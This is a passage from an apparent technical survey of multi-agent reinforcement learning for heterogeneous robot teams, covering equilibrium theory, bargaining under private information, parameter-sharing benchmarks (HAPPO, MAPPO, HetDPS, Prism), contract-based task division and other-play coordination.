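Partial agreement may be enough to avoid the longer cycles. Karelas and colleagues cite a result by Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini for games in which the two players' payoffs for each outcome are equal with probability $p$ and independent otherwise. For any $p$ above zero, best replies lead to a pure equilibrium with high probability in large games. This is encouraging for mixed teams, but real disagreements are seldom random across outcomes. For example, the crawler's objective penalizes every plan that uses a lot of charge.

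*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that when there are enough agents relative to the number of actions each has, a simple learning rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one. No simple rule of this kind reaches one in every such game.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that in some games no learning rule always reaches a Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed. But Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that this proof uses a game with exact coincidences in its payoffs and a strict definition of convergence. In games without such coincidences, one rule that always works is to pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it, though agents must find the equilibrium before they can take the first step. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule guaranteed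 to converge would need steps that are too hard to compute, but they have not proved this in general.

### When agents prefer different equilibria

Even if learning converges, the agents may prefer different outcomes. Suppose the drone and the crawler are useful only if they take the same route. Each entry below gives the drone's reward, then the crawler's.

| | Crawler goes north | Crawler goes south |
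|---|---|---|
| **Drone goes north** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Drone goes south** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both going north is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going south. The drone prefers north and the crawler prefers south. If they learn by taking turns, they settle on one of the two routes, but which one depends on where they start and who moves first. In a third equilibrium, the drone goes north with probability 2/3 and the crawler with probability 1/3. They meet only 4/9 of the time and earn 4/3 and 2/3 on average, so both do worse than on either agreed route.

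This game has the same structure as "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two people want to attend a concert together but disagree about which one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* uses it to argue that more intelligent agents would not necessarily avoid the problem. An agent that maximises the total reward would choose north, which gives 5, and one that values equality would choose south. Both rules are reasonable, but a drone that follows the first and a crawler that follows the second will take different routes. If they try to agree on a rule, they face the same disagreement, because each rule favours one of them.

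### Potential games

The route game, unlike matching pennies, has a potential, which is a quantity that rises whenever an agent improves its own reward. The potential is 1 when the robots are together and 0 when they are apart.

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extend the idea to tasks with many states. Let $V_i(s)$ be agent $i$'s expected return from state $s$ under the team's current policies, and let $V_i'(s)$ be its return once agent $i$ alone has changed its policy. The task is a *Markov potential game* if some function $\Phi$ of the state and the team's policies always changes by the same amount as that agent's return:

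$$\Phi'(s) - \Phi(s) = V_i'(s) - V_i(s)$$

This must hold for every agent, every state and every change of policy, whatever policies the other agents follow. A shared return is the simplest example of $\Phi$. The route game satisfies a weaker, *ordinal* version, which requires only that the two differences have the same sign.

The search team can satisfy the exact definition even though only the crawler's reward includes a penalty for battery use. Suppose each robot makes only one decision, and let $\Phi$ be the reward for survivors minus the crawler's battery penalty. If the drone changes its action, only the reward for survivors changes, so $\Phi$ changes by the same amount as the drone's reward. If the crawler changes its action, $\Phi$ changes by the same amount as the crawler's reward. Over many steps, however, the drone's flight path may cause the crawler to drive farther. The drone's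 choice then affects $\Phi$ through the battery penalty, which isn't part of the drone's reward, so this $\Phi$ no longer satisfies the definition.

Leonardos and colleagues show that this kind of interaction makes Markov potential games hard to recognise. A task may fail to qualify even if the choice in each state is a potential game on its own, while a task with some zero-sum states may still qualify.

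Independent learning works in these games because agent $i$'s return and $\Phi$ have the same slope with respect to agent $i$'s policy. If all the agents simultaneously take small steps that raise their own returns, $\Phi$ increases too, and no agent needs access to another's reward. The steps must be small because larger ones can overshoot, as they can with a shared reward.

A set of policies is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing only its own policy. Leonardos and colleagues prove that agents with exact gradients reach one within a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. If the agents estimate gradients from samples, the bound grows to $1/\epsilon^6$, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by 64. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that natural policy gradient, which rescales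 each step, also converges eventually. In *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (2023), Sun, Liu and colleagues improve the rate for that method to $1/\epsilon$, under mild assumptions and with exact evaluation of the policies.

Convergence to a Nash equilibrium therefore does not require identical rewards. But agents in the model of Leonardos and colleagues still observe the full state and learn together. The equilibrium may also be poor. The crawler's detour into the basement would raise the three robots' total reward by 6 but lower the crawler's own reward, so at equilibrium the crawler stays upstairs.

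### What no-regret learning guarantees

Some learning methods offer a guarantee in every game. An agent's *regret* is the reward it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, against the same moves by the others, minus the reward it actually earned. A no-regret method ensures that average regret per round falls to zero or below. Bailey and colleagues prove the stronger result that an agent's total regret stays bounded if it takes gradient steps in turn with its opponent, however the opponent updates. The agent doesn't need to know who built its partner, how its partner was trained or what its partner's objective is, which is a considerable advantage in a mixed team.

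Let $x(a)$ be the share of rounds in which the agents played the joint action $a$, and let $u_i$ be agent $i$'s reward. If no agent has positive average regret, then for every agent $i$ and every action $a_i'$,

$$\sum_a x(a)\, u_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_a x(a)\, u_i(a_i', a_{-i})$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. This is the definition of a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. If every agent uses a no-regret method, the shares approach the set of such equilibria, even if the agents' policies never settle.

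This is a weak guarantee of good outcomes. In the earlier example, two robots earn 10 if both lift a beam and 1 if both search elsewhere. If both always search, neither has any regret, because lifting alone would have earned nothing.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, agents can even make the same obvious mistake in every round. Suppose two robots each choose a route and whether to switch on a scanner. A robot earns 1 if both take the same route and loses 1 otherwise, and switching on its scanner adds 0.9 to its own reward. The robots go north together in half the rounds and south together in the other half, with both scanners off, so each earns 1 per round. Always going north with the scanner on would have earned a robot 1.9 in half the rounds and −0.1 in the rest, an average of 0.9. Neither robot has any regret, yet each could have earned 1.9 in every round by taking the same routes with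 its scanner on. Particular algorithms may well avoid this outcome, but the no-regret guarantee does not rule it out.

### Correlated equilibria are easier to compute

A *correlated equilibrium* does rule it out. A mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution and privately tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying after hearing its recommendation. The distribution in the example is not one, because a robot told to go north with its scanner off would gain by switching the scanner on.

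In the route game, a mediator could toss a coin and send both robots north or both south. Neither would gain by disobeying. The drone would earn 3 on average and the crawler 1.5, each more than twice what it earns when the two randomise separately.

Correlated equilibria are also much easier to find than Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium the agents randomise independently, so the probability of a joint action is a product of unknown probabilities. In a correlated equilibrium, the unknowns are the probabilities of the joint actions, and every condition is a linear inequality. Two agents with ten actions each have 100 unknowns and 180 conditions on deviations, which a computer can solve quickly by linear programming. The same program can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total reward. Biggar and colleagues note that finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable even with two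 players. It is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in a class where a solution always exists but no known method is always fast. With many agents, even the correlated problem becomes large, because ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions.

### Teammates who face a common opponent

Zhang (2026), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, applies this idea to teammates who value outcomes differently but face the same opponent. A co-opetition equilibrium consists of a joint distribution $x_T$ over the team's actions and a strategy $x_n$ for the opponent. It must meet two conditions:

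1. The opponent cannot do better against $x_T$ than by playing $x_n$.
2. Given $x_n$, no team member can gain by disobeying the action that the team's mediator recommends.

The mediator serves only the team, so the opponent's actions are independent of its recommendations.

Zhang illustrates this with a game of chicken between two teammates, where the opponent's choice is already clear. If both are cautious, each earns 6. If one is daring and the other cautious, the daring one earns 7 and the other 2. If both are daring, each earns 0. A designer who ignored the difference in rewards and gave each teammate the average would have both be cautious, for a total of 12. But with their real rewards, each would rather switch to daring and earn 7, and if both switch at once, the total falls to 0.

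In the best co-opetition equilibrium, both teammates are told to be cautious half the time, and each is told to be daring while the other is told to be cautious a quarter of the time. A teammate told to be cautious knows that its partner is cautious with probability 2/3. Obeying earns $\tfrac23 \times 6 + \tfrac13 \times 2 = \tfrac{14}{3}$, and being daring earns $\tfrac23 \times 7 = \tfrac{14}{3}$, so it has no reason to disobey. The team earns 10.5 in total, compared with about 9.3 in the best Nash equilibrium.

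Zhang's comparison of 10.5 with 0 exaggerates the loss from ignoring the difference in objectives, because it assumes that both teammates defect at the same time. If only one does, the team still earns 9. Zhang also proves that the loss can be arbitrarily large, but does so by making the rewards arbitrarily large.

Every finite game of this kind has a co-opetition equilibrium. Finding one is PPAD-complete, so adding an opponent removes the computational advantage of correlated equilibria. Finding the one that is best for the team is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Linear programming can find the best equilibrium quickly when the team's gain is the opponent's loss and each member's incentive to change its action is proportional to the team's. As in potential games, members' rewards can differ as long as each member gains from changing its action only when the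 team also gains.

Zhang also claims that research on "heterogeneous" multi-agent learning varies what agents can do but not their objectives. Zhang's two examples fit this claim. The proofs of Zhong and colleagues allow different actions but require a single reward, and the other example divides the team's reward equally among its members. Two examples are too few to support a claim about a whole field, and the classifications by Bettini and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues include different objectives. Still, the claim is a useful warning that a theorem about "heterogeneous agents" may not apply to agents with different objectives.

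### Private information can prevent a deal

The results so far assume that the agents know one another's rewards. If they don't, even two agents with no opponent may miss an agreement that would benefit both. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a buyer and a seller.

Suppose the drone's owner wants to buy a detour from the crawler's owner. The detour costs the seller $c$ and is worth $v$ to the buyer. Each number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other, and each party knows only its own. Ideally they would trade whenever $v > c$, which happens half the time. The average gain, counting no trade as zero, would be

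$$\int_0^1 \int_0^v (v - c)\, dc\, dv = \frac16$$

Whether any set of rules could achieve this depends on what each side must gain to be honest. A buyer with value $v$ can pretend to have a slightly lower value, $v - \delta$. It would then get the same deal as a buyer with that value, plus an extra $\delta$ whenever the trade went ahead. To make honesty worthwhile, the rules must therefore make the buyer's expected gain rise with $v$ at a rate equal to the probability of trade, which is $v$. A buyer with value 0 must not lose by taking part, so a buyer with value $v$ must expect to gain at least $v^2/2$, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, a seller with cost $c$ must expect to gain at least $(1-c)^2/2$, which also averages 1/6.

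Together they must therefore receive at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6. No rules can make up the difference without outside money, so some beneficial trades must fail.

The loss may be modest. Suppose each party names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium the buyer offers $\tfrac23 v + \tfrac1{12}$ and the seller asks for $\tfrac23 c + \tfrac14$, so they trade only if $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least 1/4. They therefore trade 9/32 of the time, although trade would benefit them half the time. The missed trades are the least valuable ones, so the parties still obtain 27/32 of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules do better in this case.

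The result also depends on doubt about whether a deal is worthwhile at all. If the buyer's value were always between 1 and 2, a fixed price of 1 would suit both parties every time. But the calculation assumes that both parties know how likely each possible value is. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that independently developed AI systems may start from different beliefs about each other, so that one means a threat seriously and the other takes it for a bluff.

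### Ways to reach agreement

Repetition helps agents cooperate if they can observe one another's behaviour and care enough about the future. Suppose two robots can each help the other in every round, which lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. If both always help, each gets 2 per round. If one stops helping and its partner then never helps again, the robot that stopped gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. Helping is therefore worthwhile if $2/(1-\gamma) \ge 3$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which means $\gamma$ must be at least 1/3.

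Repetition is less reliable when the agents want different equilibria. As the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, an agent may hold out for its favourite, hoping the other will give in. In the route game, the crawler gives up 1 in each round that it refuses to go north, but gains an extra 1 in every later round if the drone eventually agrees to go south. Private information can also make repetition less reliable, because a seller that admits to a low cost today may get low offers tomorrow if its cost stays the same.

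**Commitment** solves the route game if one agent can credibly commit to a route and the other sees this before choosing. If the drone is certain to go north, the crawler's best choice is to go north too. But if both commit to different routes at the same time, both get nothing.

Commitment can also solve the trading problem if the parties agree to terms before they learn their own values. They could agree that they will trade whenever $v > c$ and that the buyer will pay $(v^2 - c^2)/2 + 1/4$ whether or not they trade (a negative amount means that the seller pays). Both parties then do best to report honestly, every worthwhile trade takes place, and each party expects to gain 1/12. However, a buyer who turns out to have a value of 0 pays 1/12 on average and gets nothing, so the agreement must prevent it from leaving. Center on Long-Term Risk makes a related case for early agreements between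 AI developers, who can settle terms more easily before they know which terms will favour them.

**Side payments** work well if the values are known, agents can transfer reward, and someone enforces the payment. The crawler loses about 0.7 on the basement detour and the drone gains about 3.3, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off. With private values, side payments need a subsidy. If the buyer pays $c$ and the seller receives $v$ whenever they trade, both have reason to be honest, but an outsider must supply the difference, which averages 1/6.

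**Mediators** can choose between equilibria, as the coin toss does in the route game, provided that each agent gains by obeying when it expects the others to obey. A mediator with no money of its own is bound by Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem if it has only the parties' reports, but not if it can check one party's information. For example, if it can work out $c$ from the crawler's battery log, it can set the price at $c$, and the buyer will accept whenever the detour is worth more than $c$.

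## Simulation experiments with teams trained together

One network can represent any set of separate policies if its input includes each agent's index, but the proof doesn't show that training will find them. Researchers have mostly studied whether it does in simulation, with agents that share a reward and learn together. Separate networks do much better than a shared one on some tasks, and no better or slightly worse on others. This depends partly on differences between the agents' bodies, but also on whether agents need to behave differently from each other to get a high reward and whether they can observe enough to work out their own roles.

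### The standard comparison

Experimenters usually train a team on the same task under several schemes: full parameter sharing, separate networks, and often *partial sharing*, in which either similar agents share a network or all agents use one network but switch off different parts of it. They train every scheme for the same number of simulated steps and compare the returns.

If ten agents each take 1,000 steps, a shared network learns from 10,000 observations, while each separate network learns from only 1,000. But ten separate networks of the same size have ten times as many weights to store what they learn. A difference in return between the two schemes may therefore come from the amount of data or the number of weights, as well as from the need for distinct roles.

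Because the agents are tested with the partners they trained with, the comparison measures the effect of the training scheme, not how well they would work with unfamiliar partners. It also does not test agents with conflicting goals. In one group of tasks the agents originally had individual rewards, but Zhong and colleagues summed these into a single team reward before training.

### Scores on six benchmarks

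Zhong and colleagues compared HAPPO with MAPPO, the method that Yu and colleagues had found effective. HAPPO agents have separate networks and take turns updating them, while MAPPO agents all update at once and, in most of these tests, shared a network.

In the simplest benchmark, a flat world where agents spread out over targets or guide one another, HAPPO matched or beat MAPPO on every task. In the Multi-Agent MuJoCo benchmark, several agents each control part of a simulated robot's body, so one may control a front leg and another a back leg. HAPPO generally scored higher on the five standard tasks, though not by very large margins. It also did better on three tasks in which a pair of robot hands manipulates objects. The football and StarCraft benchmarks are scored in percentages, which are easier to compare.

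| Task | HAPPO (separate networks) | MAPPO (shared network) |
|---|---|---|
| Football: pass and shoot | 96.9 | 94.9 |
| Football: run, pass and shoot | 77.3 | 76.8 |
| Football: three against one and a keeper | 94.7 | 88.0 |
| Football: easy counterattack | 92.0 | 87.8 |
| Football: hard counterattack | 88.1 | 77.4 |
| StarCraft: 25 marines | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| StarCraft: marines, marauders and a medical ship (MMM2) | 88.8 | 93.8 |
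| StarCraft, newer version: five Zerg against five | 42.5 | 40.6 |
| StarCraft, newer version: ten Zerg against eleven | 16.2 | 29.7 |

The football figures are average scoring rates over six training runs, and the StarCraft figures are median win rates over at least three.

The most dramatic result came from a humanoid robot whose body Zhong and colleagues divided among 17 agents. HAPPO learned to make it walk, while MAPPO failed to learn at all. They cite this failure as evidence that agents with different jobs interfere with one another's learning even when a shared network receives each agent's index. They averaged the curves over only three runs, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

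Updating agents one at a time adds little computing time. HAPPO, which does this, took 8 to 9% longer than MAPPO to run ten million steps on a two-agent cheetah and a six-agent walking robot.

### Does the advantage grow with the differences?

Zhong and colleagues claim that their methods' advantage grows as agents become more different. The humanoid result supports this, since the margin there was far larger than on the five tasks with fewer body parts. The football results are less clear. In the order of the table, HAPPO's lead is 2.0, 0.5, 6.7, 4.2 and 10.8 percentage points, so it rises overall but not steadily, and MAPPO's score on the hard counterattack varied by about 11 points between runs. The harder drills also involve more players, so the gap might reflect team size or difficulty as much as the variety of roles.

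HAPPO and MAPPO differ both in whether agents share a network and in whether they take turns, which further complicates the comparison. In the tests with robot hands, both methods used separate networks, so that can't explain HAPPO's lead there. Zhong and colleagues isolated the effect of sharing in one experiment, by training HAPPO with a shared network on a walking robot. Sharing lowered the return, and did so more when six agents controlled the robot than when two did. This is the best evidence for their claim, but going from two agents to six changes the number of agents as well as how much they differ.

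The StarCraft results show no such advantage. HAPPO scored higher than MAPPO on five of the fifteen maps and lower on ten. HATRPO, which also uses separate networks but limits each policy change more strictly, scored higher than MAPPO on seven maps, lower on six and the same on two. Separate networks and a shared one are therefore about equally good here, as one would expect if the agents have similar jobs. On most of the ten original maps, the team has only one type of unit, and a good plan, such as concentrating fire on the nearest enemy, is much the same for every unit. A shared network loses little by using the same policy for such agents, and it learns from all of their experience.

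This explanation doesn't fit all the results. Three of the original maps have teams of mixed units, and HAPPO beat MAPPO by 0.6 points on one of them and lost by 3.8 and 5.0 on the others. The newer version of the benchmark, SMACv2, has more varied units and more random battles, so HAPPO should have pulled ahead there if the claim held generally, but MAPPO won on both maps with ten agents. One possible reason is that separate networks suit agents with fixed roles. An agent whose unit type changes between battles has to learn to play every type. A separate network must learn them all from one agent's experience, whereas a shared network can learn from every agent's.

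### Changing the reward and keeping the bodies

Amir and colleagues instead gave their agents identical bodies and varied only the reward. As in their theorems, the reward combines the agents' efforts through an inner and an outer aggregator. They measured the heterogeneity gain as the return with separate networks minus the return with a shared network.

In *goal capture*, two agents move towards two goals, and an agent's effort on a goal depends on how close it is:

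$$r_{ij} = 1 - \frac{d_{ij}}{d_{i1} + d_{i2}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s distance from goal $j$. An agent at a goal puts effort 1 into that goal and 0 into the other, while an agent halfway between the two puts 1/2 into each. In *tag*, two agents chase two scripted runners, and effort is 1 for a capture and 0 otherwise. In *football*, two agents face a scripted opponent, and they earn an extra reward that depends on how well they cover the ball and the opponent.

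| Outer and inner aggregator | Goal capture | Tag | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of maximums | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 3.47 ± 0.23 | 1.76 ± 0.72 |
| Average of maximums | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.36 ± 1.44 | 1.18 ± 0.11 |
| Minimum of averages | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 1.68 ± 0.24 | not tested |
| Average of averages | 0.00 ± 0.00 | −0.02 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.07 |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations over nine training runs, or six for football. The games use different reward scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

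When the reward is the minimum of maximums, the team does well only if each task has one committed agent. In goal capture, agents with a shared network headed for the midpoint between the goals, while agents with separate networks took one goal each. When the reward was the average of averages, the gain from separate networks disappeared in all three games. In football, the players, pitch and opponent stayed the same under both rewards. Separate networks gave a clear advantage under one reward and none under the other, so the bodies and the game alone did not determine whether they helped.

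The third row matches a finer point in the theory. In goal capture, agents can divide their effort by standing between the goals, so a minimum of averages gives no gain. In tag, each capture is all or nothing, so the team loses if both chasers pursue the same runner.

Most of the gains have the predicted sign, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. In tag, the gain under the average of maximums was 0.36 with a standard deviation of 1.44, which is hard to distinguish from zero. With eight chasers and three runners, separate networks again did better under the minimum of maximums, by 1.24 ± 0.62. On three rewards that Amir and colleagues chose as controls, separate networks did worse than a shared one, in one case by 3.7 ± 2.5.

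Negative gains like these show a disadvantage of separate networks when the reward depends on all the agents doing the same thing. A shared network can coordinate the agents more easily, whereas separate networks have to reach the same choice independently. In a simple game where eight agents each pick one of eight tasks and earn a reward only if they all pick the same one, separate networks earned 0.75 less on average than a shared network, out of a possible 1. Separate networks can represent the right plan, and Amir and colleagues report that longer training brings the negative gains back to zero, but a team with limited training would still have done better with a shared network.

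They also let a program search for the reward that would maximise the gain in goal capture, to check that they had not just picked convenient rewards. The program adjusted the two aggregators while the agents learned, making the inner one favour uneven effort and the outer one favour even scores, as the theorems predict. It did so even when it started from the opposite settings, though that test had only three runs.

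### What one network can do with better sensors

Amir and colleagues tested the effect of sensing range in goal capture, using the minimum of maximums, the reward that had produced the largest gain. They increased the radius within which agents could detect one another from 0 to 0.35, and the gain shrank.

Suppose two goals are at positions 0 and 10 on a line, and two robots start at 3 and 4. Each robot knows where the goals are relative to itself but not where its teammate is. If both follow the rule "go to the nearer goal", they go to 0. Another rule might separate them from these positions, but any fixed rule based only on a robot's own position will send both to the same goal if they start close enough together on some parts of the line. If each robot can also sense the other, the rule "go to the goal on the side away from your teammate" sends the robot at 3 to 0 and the robot at 4 to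 10, so they take different roles while running the same policy.

This is a strong argument for shared networks. When identical agents crowd round one goal, a cheap sensor would solve the problem and keep the benefit of pooled experience, so the designer would not need to give them separate networks. A role that depends on what an agent senses is also more flexible than one fixed during training. If the robots swapped starting positions, the rule would still work, and neither robot would have to cross the other's path to reach "its" goal.

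The result comes from one task and four training runs, so designers cannot use it to estimate how much sensing other tasks need. The agents also had equal abilities and only two simple roles to choose between. In the 17-agent humanoid, the agents had to learn many dissimilar movements, and the shared network still did poorly when given each agent's index. Rich observations therefore let a shared network distinguish agents, but may not be enough for it to learn all their jobs at once.

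### Sharing part of the network

The difficulty with partial sharing is to decide which agents should share a network, or which parts of it they should share.

Hu and colleagues use their measure of heterogeneity to decide which agents share a network. At regular intervals during training, their method, HetDPS, estimates how differently the agents interact with the environment and sorts them into groups, with one network for each group. When the groups change, the method matches the new ones to the old ones as closely as it can, so that agents inherit networks that have already learned something useful. The designer doesn't have to set the number of groups in advance.

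The HetDPS paper tests its method on eight StarCraft maps and in a spreading task with 15 or 30 agents, where each agent must reach a landmark of its own colour and form a tight group with the others there. It compares HetDPS with full parameter sharing (with and without an agent index), separate networks and four other partial sharing methods. It reports that HetDPS was the best or close to the best on every task with the same settings throughout, while several rivals needed tuning for each task. In the spreading task, the groups HetDPS formed closely matched the agents' colours. On one easy StarCraft map, however, three types of unit drifted towards the same policy, so grouping agents by type beforehand would have separated agents that benefited from learning together.

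Regrouping takes time. HetDPS trained at 0.71 times the speed of full sharing, compared with 0.95 for separate networks. A run that takes ten hours with full sharing would take about fourteen with HetDPS, though Hu and colleagues describe the loss of efficiency as insignificant. The number of pairs of agents to compare also grows with the square of the number of agents.

A more recent method keeps all the agents on one network and varies how strongly each uses its parts. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, start from the fact that each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and that one can write any matrix as a sum of simple patterns with different strengths. Agent $i$ uses the matrix

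$$W_i = \sum_k m_{ik}\, s_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

All agents share the patterns $u_k v_k^{\top}$ and their basic strengths $s_k$. Agent $i$ scales pattern $k$ by a multiplier $m_{ik}$, which is fixed at 1 for about half of the patterns. For the rest, each agent learns its own multiplier between 0 and 1, so it can weaken a pattern or switch it off. One extra term in the training objective pushes agents to switch on different patterns, and another keeps the patterns from overlapping.

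Prism needs much less memory than separate networks or Kaleidoscope, an earlier method that gives each agent a multiplier for every weight in a shared network. For ten agents and a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, separate networks need 655,360 weights, Kaleidoscope needs 720,896 numbers, and Prism needs at most 133,888. With 1,024 agents in a simulated swimming robot, the parts specific to individual agents took up 99.9% of Kaleidoscope's total and 15% of Prism's.

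Kim and colleagues compared Prism with full sharing, separate networks and four partial-sharing methods on a foraging game, the StarCraft benchmark SMACv2 and Multi-Agent MuJoCo, with five training runs per task. The results for full sharing and separate networks matched the pattern in the earlier experiments: full sharing did better in foraging and StarCraft, where the agents mostly do similar things, and separate networks did better in MuJoCo, where the agents control different body parts. Prism was competitive with the best method in both kinds of task, and often better in MuJoCo. It stayed competitive when every method had as many weights as separate networks, and when every method had half as many, so network size alone does not explain its results.

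In the MuJoCo comparison, all agents receive the same observation of the whole robot, so a shared network without an index must control a front leg and a back leg identically. Its poor result is therefore almost guaranteed and less informative than it looks. A shared network with an index is a fairer comparison. Prism beat that too on a four-legged robot, and Prism did worse when Kim and colleagues removed the term that encourages differences. In StarCraft, by contrast, agents learned faster when they shared a larger part of the network. No single amount of sharing was best everywhere, and designers using Prism must still choose the amount for each task.

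### Were the benchmarks too uniform?

Benchmarks with nearly identical agents can make a shared network look better than it would on a mixed team. This may well have happened with StarCraft, which researchers have used heavily to compare methods. On the map with 25 marines, for example, both MAPPO and HATRPO won every battle in the median run, so that map can't be used to tell which would work better with a mix of units.

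But the older benchmarks did include mixed teams, and shared networks did well on StarCraft maps with several unit types and on most of the MuJoCo robots. The benchmarks seem to have lacked tasks that demand very different skills from many agents at once, like the 17-part humanoid, more than they lacked variety in the agents. The experiments by Amir and colleagues also show that a benchmark of identical agents can reveal a large weakness in shared networks if the reward requires the agents to split up.

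Most benchmarks change several things at once, so it is harder to tell how performance changes as agents become more different. The spreading task, however, varies the number of colours separately from the number of agents. With 15 agents, HetDPS earned a reward of about −10 with three colours and −50 with five. With 30 agents, it earned about −300 and −350. Adding colours lowered the reward, but doubling the team lowered it far more. Rewards for teams of different sizes may not be comparable, but the figures illustrate why a gap that appears in a larger and more varied team is weak evidence about the effect of variety alone.

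The benchmarks also cover some differences between agents much better than others. Agents often control different joints or units, but in the MuJoCo tests by Kim and colleagues they all see the same thing. Those tests therefore don't represent teams whose members have different sensors, such as a drone with a camera and a crawler with a microphone. None of the benchmark comparisons here gives the agents conflicting rewards.

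### Dividing the task into contracts

Methods that differ only in how agents share a network still leave the agents to discover the division of labour through trial and error. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, divide the work explicitly. The designer supplies a diagram of the steps that complete the team's task, including any alternative routes. A program turns each step into a contract that any suitable agent can take on. The contract lists the situations in which the step may begin, which the agent can assume, and what the agent must guarantee in return. If the contract sets a time limit $t$ and a success probability $p$, the guarantee is

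$$\min_{s}\ \Pr\left(\text{step completed within } t \mid \text{start in } s\right) \ge p$$

where $s$ ranges over all the permitted starting situations. The agent must therefore succeed often enough even from the worst one. Training proceeds in a loop:

1. Assign agents to contracts and set the required probabilities so that the whole task meets its target with as little further improvement as possible.
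2. Train the agents whose success rates fall furthest short.
3. Measure the success rates again and return to the assignment.

While one agent works on a step, the others stay idle, so each agent can learn without its teammates changing their behaviour at the same time. HAPPO addresses this problem of simultaneous change by updating agents sequentially.

Klukas and Neary demonstrate the method in a maze where a king, a knight and a rook move as in chess. The pieces must press plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne, and some gates open only while two pieces hold down different plates. After about 0.94 million training steps, the king pressed the first plate on its route only 1% of the time and reached the throne from the last gate 55% of the time. The program switched to another route and gave several of the king's steps to the knight and the rook. By 2.75 million training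 steps, the six steps on the new route had estimated success rates between 98% and 100%. Each contract must require near-perfect performance because the success rates multiply, and even these estimates give only about 96% for the whole route.

They also compared the contract method with three others on three cooperative grid-world tasks. One of the other methods treats the whole team as a single learning problem, and the other two are existing methods called ATAD and LOTaD. The contract method completed every final test episode in all five training runs on each task, while the reliability of the others varied by task. In timing trials, the other methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. Teams using contracts sometimes needed more steps to finish an episode, because only one contract is active at a time.

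These results are promising for mixed teams, but Klukas and Neary did not compare their method with any other in the chess maze, the clearest test of different abilities. The tasks are also small enough for the agents to learn from a table of situations and actions, without neural networks. The designer gives the method a considerable advantage by providing the diagram of the task and a way of recognising when each step is complete. In a collapsed building, drawing that diagram could be most of the work. Idle agents must also stay out of the way, which a ground robot in a narrow passage may not be able to do. The success rates are estimates from test runs, so the formal guarantee for the whole task holds only if they are accurate for the worst starting situation.

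Unlike a jointly trained network, contracts let an agent change its method without affecting its teammates, who depend only on what it achieves. In principle, a replacement knight from another developer could join the team if it met the same contracts, and the king and rook would not need retraining. Klukas and Neary have reassigned steps only between agents within one training process, not to an agent from outside it.

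## Experiments with partners that never trained together

Agents that train together can develop conventions that a newcomer doesn't share. When paired with a newcomer, agents lose almost their whole score in one card game but seem to lose nothing in a chase game with drones. Training with varied partners often helps. But most of the experiments change only how the partner was trained, and the partner still has the body the agent expects.

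### The lever game

Joint training rewards a team for understanding its own signals, even if a stranger would not understand them. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two agents each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward; otherwise they receive nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The levers are otherwise identical.

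Suppose both agents start by pulling each lever with probability 0.1, and agent 1's probability for one of the nine drifts up to 0.12 by chance. That lever is now worth 0.12 to agent 2, and each of the other eight is worth slightly less than 0.10. Agent 2 therefore pulls it more often, which makes it worth more to agent 1. Eventually both pull it every time and earn 1. Each training run settles on one of the nine levers at random in this way, so two agents from separate runs match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average.

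Hu, Lerer and colleagues' remedy, *other-play*, keeps agents from relying on such accidents. During training, the program randomly relabels the game for each agent, using only relabellings that leave the game itself unchanged. These relabellings are the game's symmetries. If $\phi$ is a random symmetry, the agents maximise

$$J_{OP} = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[ J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big) \right]$$

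In the lever game, $\phi$ shuffles the nine equal levers. If each agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $q$, this becomes

$$J_{OP} = 0.9\,q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{9}$$

because two agents that both choose among the shuffled levers match one time in nine. The best choice is $q = 1$, which earns 0.9.

| Training method | With its training partner | With an agent from another run of the same method |
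|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1 | 0.11 |
| Other-play | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The formula also has a much lower peak at $q = 0$, where learning could get stuck, but the agents in the paper's 30 runs learned to pull the 0.9 lever.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues prove that if both designers use other-play, neither can do better by switching to another method. This guarantee may not cover agents from different developers, who may use different methods. An other-play agent always pulls the 0.9 lever and a self-play agent never does, so together they score 0, which is worse than two self-play agents from separate runs do on average.

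### Conventions in a card game

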